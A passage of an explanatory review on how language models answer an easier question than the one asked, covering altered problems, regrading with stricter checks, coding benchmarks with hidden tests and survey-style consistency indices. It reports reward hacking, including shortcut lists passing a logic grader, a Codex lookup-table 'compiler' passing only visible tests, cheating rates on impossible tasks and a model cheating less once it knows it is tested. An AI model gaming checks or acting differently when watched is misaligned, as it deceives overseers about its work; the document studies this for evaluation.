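Ran and colleagues carried out a stricter version of the test in August 2026, with 67 altered problems in atmospheric science. For each one, they recorded in advance the wrong answer that the familiar method would give. One original problem has an "east wind", which blows from the east. The altered version has an "eastward wind", which blows towards the east, so the temperature change has the opposite sign. The model gave the answer with the original sign in 8 of 27 runs.

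The table shows how often each model failed an altered problem after solving its original.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 36% | 29% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 21% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 21% | 6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 3% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, tested only with reasoning on, also failed 3% of the time. More capable models failed less, and reasoning helped all four models in the table, contrary to what Jang and colleagues had found. The newer models may have improved, but the tasks also differ. The atmospheric problems need a calculation, which models had to do by writing a program, whereas many ReasoningTrap puzzles need almost no work once the solver accepts the condition.

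These percentages include every kind of failure, not only answers that matched the predicted wrong one. Ran and colleagues counted a match only if every number in an answer was within 2% of its predicted wrong value. The clearest case is a problem about two balls sliding towards each other. The altered version makes the balls so large that they meet before the halfway point, and in 18 of 27 runs the model gave exactly the answer that ignores their size.

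The low rates for the best models are probably underestimates. GPT-5.5 proposed 62 of the 67 alterations, and the researchers kept a problem only if a frontier model could solve it. They therefore treat these rates as a lower bound. The trends with capability and reasoning are more reliable, since they also appear among models that were not used to build the test.

*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) includes an altered version of the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a game-show contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another door with no prize behind it, and the contestant is more likely to win by switching to the remaining door. In the altered version, staying is the right choice, but several models still answered "switch". Across the paper's disguised versions of classic problems, models without an active chain of thought did worst, which suggests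 that reasoning helps.

None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026. Testing those models will require far more than 67 pairs, because a model with a 3% failure rate would make about two errors on that many, too few to calculate a match share.

### Habit and ease

Some altered questions resemble a familiar question that is also easier to answer. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) asked seven open-weight models whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Six of the seven preferred walking in all six phrasings of the question. As the distance changed, their preferences shifted in much the same way as for a trip to a coffee shop. The models were apparently answering the familiar question, "Is this close enough to walk?"

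With the infertile rabbits, by contrast, the familiar question is harder, because working out Fibonacci numbers takes more effort than seeing that the number of rabbits stays the same. People's scores in *The Riddle Riddle* suggest that many of its altered riddles are also easier than the originals for someone who doesn't know the riddles, yet the models solved the originals and failed the altered versions.

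Psychologists have seen this in people. *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* (Haq, Chhaya and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments by Abraham and Edith Luchins in which participants measuring out water with jugs kept using a complicated method they had learned, even when a simple one would do.

Satisficing cannot explain errors of this kind, because a model that reinterprets "infertile" and then calculates a whole sequence saves no effort. Kahneman's account fits better, since a memorised solution is easy to recall, but it fits only partly, because the question about infertile rabbits is not hard.

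Reinforcement learning could strengthen a habit even if it saves no effort, since the pr/b comparison depends only on reward. If every rabbit problem in the training set calls for Fibonacci numbers, a model that applies them without checking the conditions gets as much reward as one that checks. If the training set also included altered versions, the model that checks would get more. This is a prediction from the theory, and none of the experiments above tested it.

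To test whether a model answers the original question out of habit or because it is easier, a tester can balance the pairs as with ambiguous questions, so that the original is easier than the altered version in half of them and harder in the rest. People who know neither version can judge the difficulty. If the model gives the original's answer about equally often in both halves, that suggests habit. A preference for easier questions is more likely if it does so mainly where the original is easier. Pairs like the infertile rabbits should be reported separately, because the question the model answered in that case was not easier.

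## Grading the same answer with a stricter check

A tester who has a better grader than the one in training can examine the rewarded responses themselves, without writing any new questions. The tester runs the stricter check on responses that the narrow grader has already scored, then compares the two pass rates:

regrading gap = pass rate under the narrow grader − pass rate under the stricter check

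When a stricter check exists, regrading the same answer with it is the most direct way to measure question substitution. Only the grader changes, so the tester does not need control questions to account for difficulty. The tester can also regrade stored responses to ordinary tasks, which gives the model no extra reason to suspect a test.

In the drug example, the narrow grader might accept 90 of 100 responses. A pharmacist then reads the same 100 alongside the patients' histories, and accepts a response only if the drug is right and the stated reasons hold for that patient. If the pharmacist accepts 60, the regrading gap is 30 points. This gap can understate the number of accepted errors, because the pharmacist may also accept responses that the narrow grader rejected. If the narrow grader rejected 5 of the pharmacist's 60 because they gave the drug's name instead of a letter, then only 55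 responses passed both checks, and 35 of the narrow grader's 90 were accepted errors. A tester should therefore report how many responses passed only the narrow grader and how many passed only the stricter check.

The stricter check can also be wrong. If 80% of responses are correct and the check wrongly rejects a tenth of those, the gap grows by 8 points without any substitution. Reading a sample of the responses the graders disagree on shows how often this happens.

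### A list in place of a rule

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) regraded answers to logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle gives facts about some trains and their cars, such as the cars' colours, and labels each train eastbound or westbound. The model has to write a short logical rule that explains the labels. It could instead answer the easier question of which trains are eastbound, because the prompt already contains that answer.

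The narrow grader runs the response as a logic program and checks that it labels every train correctly, so a response that only lists the eastbound trains passes. The grader can't simply compare the response with a stored rule, because many differently written rules are equivalent. To expose such lists, Helff and colleagues rename every train and car, keep the colours and other properties the same, and run the same response on the renamed puzzle.

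| | Original puzzle | Renamed puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | train0 has a red car, train1 has a blue car | t1 has a red car, t2 has a blue car |
| Correct labels | train0 east, train1 west | t1 east, t2 west |
| Response: "A train is eastbound if it has a red car" | Passes | Passes |
| Response: "train0 is eastbound, train1 is westbound" | Passes | Fails |

The model is given only the original puzzle. A rule about colours still works after the trains are renamed, but a list of train names fails because those names are no longer in the puzzle. Helff and colleagues count a response as a shortcut if it passes on the original puzzle and fails on the renamed one.

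### Shortcuts by model, difficulty and effort

Each model answered 1,000 puzzles once, 250 in each of four difficulty tiers. The first three columns of figures below cover the hardest tier. The pass rate on the original puzzles equals the pass rate after renaming plus the shortcut rate.

| Model | Passed, original names | Passed, new names | Gap (points) | Shortcuts in all 1,000 puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
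| GPT-5 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 68% | 44% | 24 | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 30% | 23% | 7 | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 77% | 3% | 74 | 368 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 5% | 2% | 3 | 13 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 2% | 2% | 0 | 0 |

The narrow grader would have ranked GPT-5 nano, the smallest GPT-5 model, first on the hardest puzzles. Almost all its accepted responses to those puzzles were shortcuts. The other models in the study, including GPT-4o and three Ministral models from Mistral, produced no shortcuts. A count of zero in 1,000 is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.3%.

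Shortcuts were much more common on hard puzzles. GPT-5 nano produced 368 of the study's 500 shortcuts, but the pattern holds without it, since 128 of the other 132 came from the two harder tiers. The pr/b comparison predicts this pattern for a grader that rewards a list as much as a rule.

GPT-5 mini also produced more shortcuts at higher reasoning effort, with none at low, 32 at medium and 83 at high. Helff and colleagues suggest that the model may spend some of the extra computation on finding ways past the grader. It clearly spent some on solving the puzzles too, because its pass rate on the renamed puzzles in the hardest tier rose from 8% to 44%.

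On one puzzle, GPT-5 mini named ten eastbound trains. Some of the other lists looked like rules. On another puzzle, GPT-5 wrote that a train is eastbound if it has car0_1 or any of several other named cars, up to car10_1. The named cars pick out particular trains, so this is still a list. Renaming exposes it because the cars get new names too.

Helff and colleagues interpret the disguised version as a sign that training may reward concealment. A simpler explanation is that the model wrote its answer as a rule because the prompt asked for one. A plain list passed the same grader, so the disguise gave no advantage in this test, although OpenAI may have used other graders in training.

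Renaming probably misses some lists. A response could identify each eastbound train by its properties rather than by name, with one clause for the train with a short red car and another for the train with two blue cars, and it would still pass. To catch these lists, a tester could run the response on new trains that follow the same rule.

### Training one model with two graders

To test whether the grader can cause such lists, Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter model from the open OLMo family on the train puzzles. Both runs followed the training procedure that OLMo's developers publish and differed only in the grader. One run rewarded responses that passed on the original puzzle, and the other rewarded responses that passed on the renamed one.

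Each run lasted about 500 steps, and the researchers tracked both scores throughout. In the run with the narrow grader, the two scores rose together until about step 250. The narrow score then kept climbing while the score on renamed puzzles levelled off. By the end they were about 3.5 points apart, on a scale with a maximum of 10. In the other run, the gap stayed near zero.

The gap probably opened late because the model rarely sampled lists at first. The released OLMo-3 7B produced none in its 1,000 puzzles.

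This is the strongest evidence in the study that a narrow grader can produce question substitution. It comes from one run per grader on one small model. The test puzzles were of the same kind as the training puzzles, so the experiment does not show that a model trained this way would substitute easier questions in other tasks.

### What caused the lists in released models

The comparison between released models is weaker evidence. Helff and colleagues attribute the lists to RLVR because only models they class as RLVR-trained produced any, but they presume the training method for OpenAI's models. The training of the three OLMo models is known, and all three went through RLVR. OLMo-3.1, which had more RLVR than OLMo-3, produced 13 lists. The other two produced none, so RLVR alone is evidently not enough to cause the lists.

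The groups differ in other ways. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 used about 300 to 400 tokens per puzzle, while GPT-5 nano used about 6,200. GPT-5 mini also produced no lists when it reasoned briefly, so some of the zeros could be due to short reasoning. The Ministral models reasoned for longer, but only 47–61% of their responses were valid logic programs, so a list had fewer chances to pass.

A list might also be a fallback that the model writes after looking for a rule and failing to find one. Helff and colleagues favour this explanation for the larger models, though they could not inspect the reasoning of the GPT-5 family. A fallback still counts as question substitution if the model presents the list as the rule. But if the model writes lists only after failing, preventing them would not produce more correct rules, whereas it could if the model turns to lists before looking for rules it could have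 found.

A tester can separate these cases by sampling each puzzle many times. A model that writes lists only as a fallback should produce almost none on puzzles where it usually finds the rule. This study sampled only one response per puzzle, so its results cannot separate the cases. The levelling-off in the training run cannot separate them either, because a model that had reached the limit of its ability would show the same curve.

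### Right answers with unsound reasoning

In mathematics and logic, the usual narrow grader checks the final answer, and the stricter check tests whether each step of the reasoning follows from the problem and the steps before it. An answer that passes the first and fails the second counts as question substitution only if the task called for an argument, because someone who asked just for a number got what they asked for, however the model found it.

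In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026) measured both before and after training. They used ProverQA, a set of synthetic problems in which the model reads numbered statements about invented people and decides whether a further statement is true or false. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 769 of these problems and gave full reward for a correct answer in the right format.

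On the hard test problems, the share of responses with a right answer rose from 46.0% to 91.3%, but the share with both a right answer and sound reasoning rose only from 9.0% to 22.0%. The regrading gap therefore grew from 37 to 69 percentage points.

However, the gap grew mainly because the model gave many more right answers. The share of right answers with unsound reasoning fell slightly, from 80% before training to 76% after, so a given right answer was no less trustworthy even though unsound ones had become far more common. The gap alone doesn't show this, so it makes sense to also report the share of accepted responses that fail the stricter check.

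The stricter check in this experiment was another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, which may have misjudged some arguments. Chen and colleagues also trained the same starting model with a reward that it received in full only when a formal prover had verified every step. That version answered 93.0% of the hard problems correctly, and the judge model found its reasoning sound in 76.1%. The starting model could evidently learn to argue much better than it did when trained with the answer-only reward. Part of the difference may come from presentation, since this version wrote its steps in a structured format that a judge could follow more easily.

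Human graders found a similar gap on harder mathematics. In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected solutions by two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, to 146 competition problems that ask for an answer. Mathematics graduate students with competition experience marked the reasoning, and different annotators reviewed each mark over three rounds.

| Source of problems | Problems | Right answers | Sound reasoning |
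|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Mathematical Olympiad, preliminary round | 59 | 88.1% | 47.5% |
| Online high-school olympiad problems | 56 | 92.9% | 53.6% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | 31 | 41.9% | 0% |
| All | 146 | 80.1% | 39.7% |

Of the 117 right answers, 58 had sound reasoning, but none of the 13 right answers to International Mathematical Olympiad problems did. The graders sorted the faults into guesses, circular arguments, mishandled inequalities, miscalculations and other logical errors. A guess here usually involves some work, such as trying a few small cases, spotting a pattern and assuming that it always holds.

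Guesses of this kind come closest to question substitution, because the model has found what the answer probably is and presented it as if it had derived it. Miscalculations that happen to cancel out are ordinary errors. The 59 unsound solutions include both kinds, so at most 59 solutions in this set involve substitution.

### Why the gap is small on some mathematics problems

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, reached the opposite conclusion about mathematics. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare models' solutions to MATH-500 problems with reference solutions, and found that a solution's answer and reasoning were almost always both right or both wrong. Mismatches were more common when models had to say which of two responses was better and explain why. The explanation was flawed in 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 34% of Claude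 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of those from a small model trained for the task.

Wang and colleagues explain the contrast by the number of possible answers. A model guessing between two responses is right half the time, while one guessing a number is almost always wrong. This accounts for blind guessing, but other results show it can't be the full explanation.

Suppose a model reasons soundly on a share v of problems and gets a share g of the rest right anyway. The regrading gap is then (1 − v) × g. The published rates are enough to calculate g, which equals the gap divided by 1 − v, the share of responses without sound reasoning.

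| Test | Possible answers | Gap (points) | Right answers among unsound responses (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProverQA, hard, before training | 2 | 37 | 41% |
| ProverQA, hard, after training | 2 | 69 | 89% |
| Knights and Knaves, eight people, after training | 256 | 46 | 89% |
| Competition problems | Usually many | 40 | 67% |

When its reasoning was unsound, the ProverQA model did no better than a coin toss before training but was right 89% of the time afterward, so it was no longer guessing blindly. In a Knights and Knaves puzzle, the solver has to work out which people always tell the truth and which always lie. With eight people there are 256 combinations, so a blind guess would succeed 0.4% of the time. Chen and colleagues found that a model trained on answers alone solved 94.3% of these puzzles but reasoned soundly on 47.9%.

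A high g could have several causes. The argument might be mostly right, with one bad step that doesn't affect the result. The model might compute something it doesn't write down. Synthetic problems might contain a pattern that gives away the answer, and a model that relied on it would be answering an easier question. The published rates are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

By the same formula, the gap can be small on MATH-500 whatever the value of g. MATH-500 is easy for recent models, and a model that reasons soundly on 95% of problems cannot have a gap above 5 points. The models that Guo and colleagues tested reasoned soundly on none of the hardest olympiad problems.

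Differences between the checks may explain part of the disagreement. The human graders looked for any gap in the logic, whereas a model that compares a solution with a reference may accept a solution with a missing step. Naik and colleagues found that model graders sometimes supply the missing argument. In a test on 49 explanations, Wang and colleagues found that even Gemini 2.5 Pro judged a critique's quality correctly only 73% of the time when asked directly, compared with 92% when it compared the critique's main points with those of a human critique. Neither mathematics study applied the other's check, so it is unknown how much of the disagreement comes from difficulty and how much from strictness. Having the same graders mark solutions from both sets would show how much each contributes.

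### What current models can prove

Checking by machine avoids the problem of unreliable judges. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou had 24 models write, check and repair proofs in a simple formal language. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek 3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all score between 87.6% and 91.5% on MATH-500, but they scored 35%, 49% and 94% respectively on one of the proof-writing tasks, a large difference in ability that their final answers had hidden. Models also often wrote proof steps that they correctly rejected when shown them in isolation.

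The models in these studies are now old. The newest ones can write very long proofs that a computer accepts. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the model took 30 hours to formalize the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, or put it into a form that a computer can check. When such a model reasons unsoundly, at least on competition problems, it is therefore much less likely to be because it can't write a rigorous argument.

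That doesn't eliminate the regrading gap. A model that can prove a result may still give a loose argument when only the answer earns reward, just as the model trained on ProverQA answers gave worse arguments than its counterpart whose steps were checked. A tester has to measure the gap on the current model, using problems hard enough for a gap to appear.

### Programs that pass only the visible tests

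Software developers can often make a stricter check by keeping some tests hidden. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) does this for 30 large programming tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. Each task has a written specification, visible tests that the coding agent can run any number of times, and hidden tests. On average, a task has 59 visible tests and 93 hidden ones.

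The visible tests check one feature at a time. For a database, one test selects rows, another joins two tables, and another groups the results. The hidden tests combine these features, as users will according to the specification. A reference program passes both sets, so the hidden tests can be passed.

The gap is the share of visible tests a program passes minus the share of hidden tests it passes. Here it describes a single program, so a gap of 65 points does not mean that 65% of programs are accepted errors. A program that passes no tests has a gap of zero, as some agents' broken compilers did on the C compiler task, so a tester should report both pass rates beside the gap.

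Nearly all the agents passed almost all the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. Models that did better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, tended to have smaller gaps between the two scores, though even the strongest had a gap. Claude Code, an agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.6, had gaps of 43 to 48 points, depending on the procedure for choosing which version of the program to improve next.

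Tasks with longer reference programs tended to have larger gaps. Below 10,000 lines, the worst gap was 21 points. Above 25,000 lines, it was 100 points, meaning a program passed every visible test and no hidden one. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in length. Length accounted for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

Sparser testing may explain some of this growth. The short tasks average about ten visible tests per thousand lines of reference code, and the long ones about one. The comparison across tasks doesn't show whether greater program length itself makes substitution more likely or whether longer programs just have graders that check less of the program.

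### Exploits and parts that do not fit together

The most blatant case in Zhao and colleagues' study was a C compiler written by OpenAI's agent Codex. A compiler translates a program into instructions a machine can run. Codex ran each visible test program through a compiler already on the machine, recorded the output, and stored it in a table of about 2,900 lines. Its "compiler" looked up the input in the table and produced code that printed the stored output. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

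Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure around the agent chose the table over this compiler because the table scored higher on the visible tests. The model was not trained during the run, so selection by a narrow grader can favour answers to the easier question even without changes to the model's weights.

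Deliberate exploits like this were rare. Much more often, the parts of a program worked on their own but failed when combined. In one database, the code for grouping results could not find columns that the code for joining tables had added. The program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues do not regard such cases as deliberate. Weaker models produced more of them.

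Such a failure is question substitution only if the agent could have made the parts work together; otherwise it is a plain error. When Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible set, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests that the agent could already combine the features but had no test that required it. However, the task has only 11 hidden tests, so each one is worth 9 points. On several other tasks the gap barely moved, which suggests that the agent lacked the ability. On the C compiler task the gap grew by 25 points, as the agent struggled to satisfy more tests at once.

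A narrow set of tests can have the same effect even when people supervise the work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote another C compiler, 186,000 lines long, under continuous human supervision and tested against more than 900 standard programs. It passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests for the task and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Most of its failures were on invalid programs, such as one that passes three values to a function that takes two. A proper compiler reports an error, but this one compiled them. The standard tests contained only valid programs, so they had not checked whether the compiler rejected invalid ones.

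A stricter check can also test for something the task did not require. In an earlier experiment, which the SpecBench paper reprints, agents tried to speed up GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. The visible score was the kernel's speed on its own, and the hidden score was the speed of training a whole model that used it. In 73.8% of cases, the visible score improved but the hidden score did not. Some of these kernels were broken or worked only in special cases. Others may have been faster but made no measurable difference because the kernel took up little of the training time. If the task was to write a faster kernel, only the broken or overspecialised ones would be accepted errors.

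### Recent figures from system cards

Developers publish related figures in system cards, the reports on testing that accompany new models. One common test gives a model coding problems that have no honest solution. Any response that passes must be either an error that the grader accepted or the result of tampering, so the tester doesn't need a second grader.

*Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the following rates of cheating on impossible tasks. In the second kind of task, the model operates a computer through its screen.

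| Task and prompt | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, no warning | 37.5% | 45.0% |
| Coding, warning against cheating | 20.0% | 37.5% |
| Computer use, no warning | 13.3% | 24.0% |
| Computer use, warning against cheating | 3.8% | 31.6% |

The newer model cheated less in every condition. A warning made it cheat less on both kinds of task, which suggests that it could often have avoided cheating without the warning. The older model cheated more on the computer tasks after a warning. These rates can't be compared with the gaps in SpecBench, because every problem here is impossible and an agent in ordinary use rarely meets one.

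The April figures also don't describe Anthropic's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews that model's results on impossible tasks, which are in its November system card. Outside testers in peralice's group ran Claude Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, on an unfinished benchmark they are building from environments with planted ways to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on average, compared with about 30% for the next best model, Opus 5.5. Fable 5.2 may cheat more often than that in ordinary work, because in one such environment it cheats much less when it learns that the task is a benchmark.

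## Looking for patterns across many answers

Regrading requires a stricter check, which many tasks don't have. A tester can still learn something from how a model's answers fit together, without knowing which are right. When a questionnaire contains no attention checks, survey researchers similarly look for respondents whose answers are too uniform, contradict one another or form unlikely combinations.

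### Five survey indices

The longstring index is the length of a respondent's longest run of identical answers. Someone who answers 4, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 5 has a longstring index of 4. Intra-individual response variability is the standard deviation of one person's answers across a set of items. A low value may mean that the person stayed in one part of the scale without reading, or that the items all ask about the same thing. *Detecting Careless Responding in Survey Data Using Stochastic Gradient Boosting* therefore recommends calculating the variability across several topics and including reversed items.

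A reversed item states the opposite of another item. For example, "I am usually quiet" reverses "I am talkative". To measure contradictions, researchers select pairs of items that most people answer in opposite ways. For each respondent, they correlate the answers to the first item of every pair with the answers to the second. The correlation should be strongly negative for a careful respondent and near zero for one who answers at random. Personal reliability is a similar measure for items that should agree. Researchers split each scale in half and correlate each person's two sets of half-scores.

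Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual a whole combination of answers is:

D² = (x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m)

In this formula, x is the list of one person's answers, m is the list of average answers, and S is the covariance matrix, which records how much each item varies and how the items vary together. If two items correlate at .8, someone who is one standard deviation above average on both has a D² of 1.1. Someone who is one standard deviation above average on the first and one below on the second has a D² of 10, although neither answer is unusual by itself. The free R package *careless* computes all of these indices.

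### How well the indices detect careless people

*Careless responding detection revisited* (Goldammer, Stöckli and colleagues, 2024) reports that simulations by Adam Meade and Bartholomew Craig in 2012 supported the contradiction indices and Mahalanobis distance. Because simulated carelessness can be easier to detect than human carelessness, Goldammer and colleagues ran experiments. In the first, 357 conscripts watched a five-minute video of a man presenting himself, then rated his personality on 60 items, half of them negatively worded. The experimenters asked one group to answer carefully, another to answer carelessly for the last third, and another to answer carelessly throughout.

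The table gives the probability that a measure ranks a random careless respondent as more careless than a random careful one. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Measure | Careless on the last third | Careless throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Personal reliability | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Contradictions between opposite items | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Longstring | No better than chance | 0.64 |
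| Low variation | No better than chance | 0.62 |
| Three bogus items | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| All effective indices together | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The last row also includes response time and several other indices. At a cutoff that wrongly flagged 5% of careful respondents, this combination detected 73% of those who were careless throughout, while the bogus items detected 47%.

The design may have put longstring at a disadvantage, because the experimenters had told careless participants to avoid being caught, which discourages giving the same answer every time. Wiernik had objected to an earlier experiment by Goldammer's group on similar grounds, arguing that its instructions produced only random answers. Longstring did better in *More than just noise* (2026), where nobody had asked respondents to be careless. The longest run of identical answers averaged 15 among respondents who failed an instructed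 item and 9 among those who passed. In simulations reported in *An Exact Marginal Likelihood for Inference under Careless Responding* (2026), longstring screening worked only against people who repeat one answer. Each index suits one kind of carelessness, so researchers generally recommend combining several, as *Understanding when mixture models effectively identify careless responding* notes.

### Counting a model's answers

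For a language model, the closest equivalent of a long run of identical answers is giving the same verdict on nearly every item. If each item has its own conversation, the order of the items doesn't matter, so the tester counts how often the model gives each verdict instead of measuring runs.

Suppose a model reviews 200 programs, and the tester knows that 100 of them are buggy but not which ones. The model calls 190 correct. Only 100 programs are correct, so at least 90 of those it approved have bugs. In general:

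missed bugs ≥ programs called correct − programs that are correct

The model's accuracy must lie between 45% and 55%. If it had called exactly 100 programs correct, the formula would give a minimum of zero errors, even though the model could have misjudged every program. The count therefore proves that there are errors only when it is above or below 100.

The count also does not explain the errors. A model that came to give the same verdict every time during training would produce it, but so would a model that checks for bugs but can't detect them. Lopsided verdicts remain common. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found extreme preferences for "yes" or "no" in current models, including reasoning models, though the preferred answer varied by model. A tester can estimate such a preference by replacing the question with content-free text and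 seeing which answer the model favours, a method that dates from 2021.

The same arithmetic applies when a model favors one answer position. If 200 questions have their correct answers spread evenly across A, B, C and D, B is correct 50 times. A model that chooses B 80 times has chosen it wrongly at least 30 times.

To find contradictions, the tester asks "Is this program free of bugs?" in one conversation and "Does this program contain a bug?" in another. The model contradicts itself if it gives the same answer to both. Exactly one answer in each contradictory pair is wrong, so if 28 of 100 pairs are contradictory, at least 28 of the 200 answers are wrong. If the model answered "yes" to both questions in 24 of those 28 pairs, it probably leans towards agreeing.

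### One template for different questions

A model can also write much the same reasoning for every question. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) call this "template collapse" when the reasoning still varies between attempts at one question but no longer depends on the question. Measuring how much attempts at a single question vary will not reveal it.

Their test takes P prompts and several pieces of reasoning that the model wrote for each. It calculates the probability the model assigns to each piece of reasoning after each prompt, and counts how often that probability is highest for the prompt the reasoning was written for. If the reasoning doesn't depend on the prompt, this happens 1/P of the time, or 1.6% with 64 prompts.

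Wang and colleagues tracked this score while training small models by reinforcement learning on puzzles, mathematics and other tasks. The score fell before the success rate did, even though answers to the same prompt remained varied. Across runs, a related score correlated with success at .39, while measures of variety correlated with it at −.11 to −.14. They attribute the collapse to prompts on which all attempts earn similar rewards. On these prompts, they argue, the changes to the model come mostly from other terms in the training objective, which treat every prompt alike.

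A tester who cannot obtain the probabilities can ask a person to match each piece of reasoning to its question. In the drug example, all the patients should have the same condition, or its name would identify the patient. The tester should also remove ages and other details that a model could copy into a template. If the person still can't match the reasoning to the patients, the model probably made little use of their histories, which is a fault only if the histories should have affected the reasoning.

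### Llama labels under shuffled and reversed questions

*Old Experience Helps* (Li, 2025) applied survey techniques to models that label texts. The data were abstracts of 816 biomedical papers. Experts had labelled each paper's main contribution as a new finding (645 papers), a technical advance (109) or an interesting hypothesis (62). Three sizes of Llama 3.1 chose among the same labels, answering with a single letter and no written reasoning.

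Li then changed the question in three ways. The first version swapped which letter (A, B or C) went with each category. The second kept each category's letter but changed its position in the list, which separates a preference for a letter from a preference for a position. The third asked what the main contribution was *not*, with pairs of categories as the options.

The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, changed 10.5–25.4% of its labels, depending on the alteration. The largest, with 405 billion, still changed slightly over 5% on average. Li considers the reversed question the strongest signal of unreliability, but its paired options and negation also make it harder to answer, so some of the changed labels may simply be mistakes in answering it.

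These changes could affect research that uses the labels. With the 70-billion-parameter model's original labels, technical advances appeared to earn significantly fewer citations than new findings. With labels from the reversed question, the difference was close to zero and no longer significant.

Li also proposed a reliability score. The model answers a separate yes-or-no question about each category, and the probabilities of "yes" are rescaled to add up to 1. With k categories and rescaled probabilities p₁ to p_k, the score is:

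R = Σ pᵢ ln(k·pᵢ)

R is zero when the model assigns every category the same probability. With three categories, R is about 0.7 for probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5%, and its maximum is 1.1. Li counts a label as unreliable if R is 0.36 or less, which corresponds to a probability of about 75% for the top category.

| Model | Interesting hypothesis | Technical advance | New finding |
|---|---|---|---|
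| Llama 3.1 8B | 60% unreliable | 36% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13% | 6% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16% | 4% | 4% |

Li reports that about half of the *correct* labels in rare categories had low reliability. The table combines correct and incorrect labels, so readers cannot use it to check that figure, and its percentages for the two larger models are much lower. Rarity also does not fully explain the low reliability, since labels for technical advances were at least as reliable as those for new findings, which are much more common.

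For hypothesis papers, labels that changed were often more accurate than labels that stayed the same, by up to 55 percentage points. This may be because "new finding" is the right label for 79% of the papers, so a model can do well by favouring it. Such a model would keep giving hypothesis papers the same wrong label, so a change could only help. It would be answering what kind of contribution papers usually make instead of what kind this paper makes.

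Reinforcement learning against a grader did not cause these results. Llama's developer had trained the models on example responses and on preferences between responses.

### Order and wording in survey answers

Researchers had already tested whether models share the biases of human respondents. In 2024, Tjuatja and colleagues tested nine models on 2,578 pairs of questions and found that they generally did not. In 2025, Braun found that models leaned towards "no" in English, whereas people tend to agree with what a question suggests.

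Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, put 62 questions from the World Values Survey to nine models. They used 12 versions of each question, with changes such as typing errors, paraphrases and reversed options, and asked each model every version 25 times. This produced 167,400 interviews.

Every model chose an option more often when it came last than when it came first. The smallest increase was 5%, and the largest, for Llama 3.1 8B, was more than twentyfold. Reversing the order of the options left Gemini 1.5 Pro's distribution of answers exactly the same on 69% of questions, and the smallest Llama's on none. Combining a paraphrase with reversed options disrupted the answers most for eight of the nine models.

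The models read the options as text but favoured the last one, as people tend to do when an interviewer reads the list aloud. Krosnick's theory predicts the opposite order effect for printed lists. A tester should therefore check for any preferred position instead of assuming that a shortcut favours the top of the list.

The models are old, and they answered without a chain of thought. More recent work still finds large order effects in small models. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the answer scale moved the average answer of models built on a small Phi-3 by about 0.20, on a range from 0 to 1. Reasoning may help with some failures. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) counted off-target answers, including ones that did not match the question, among 3,160 responses from each of three small models. With reasoning, the counts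 fell from 123 to 69, from 116 to 44 and from 41 to 10.

### Newer models that are too consistent

In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) tested 37 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model answered 68 questions about work in the role of each of 100 real Lithuanian employees, whose own answers were available for comparison.

Within one questionnaire, the models' answers had an average standard deviation of 0.79, compared with 1.19 for people. In a person, such low variation might suggest carelessness. The models' answers were also unusually coherent. On average, 67% of the pairs of traits that the questionnaire treats as separate failed a standard test of distinctness, compared with 33% in the human data. An index based on contradictions could therefore rate these models as exceptionally careful.

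Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė suggest that a model may reduce a detailed profile to a single trait, such as "hardworking", and answer every item to match. If so, the model is answering "What would a hardworking employee say?" instead of considering each item. They present this as a hypothesis and did not test it.

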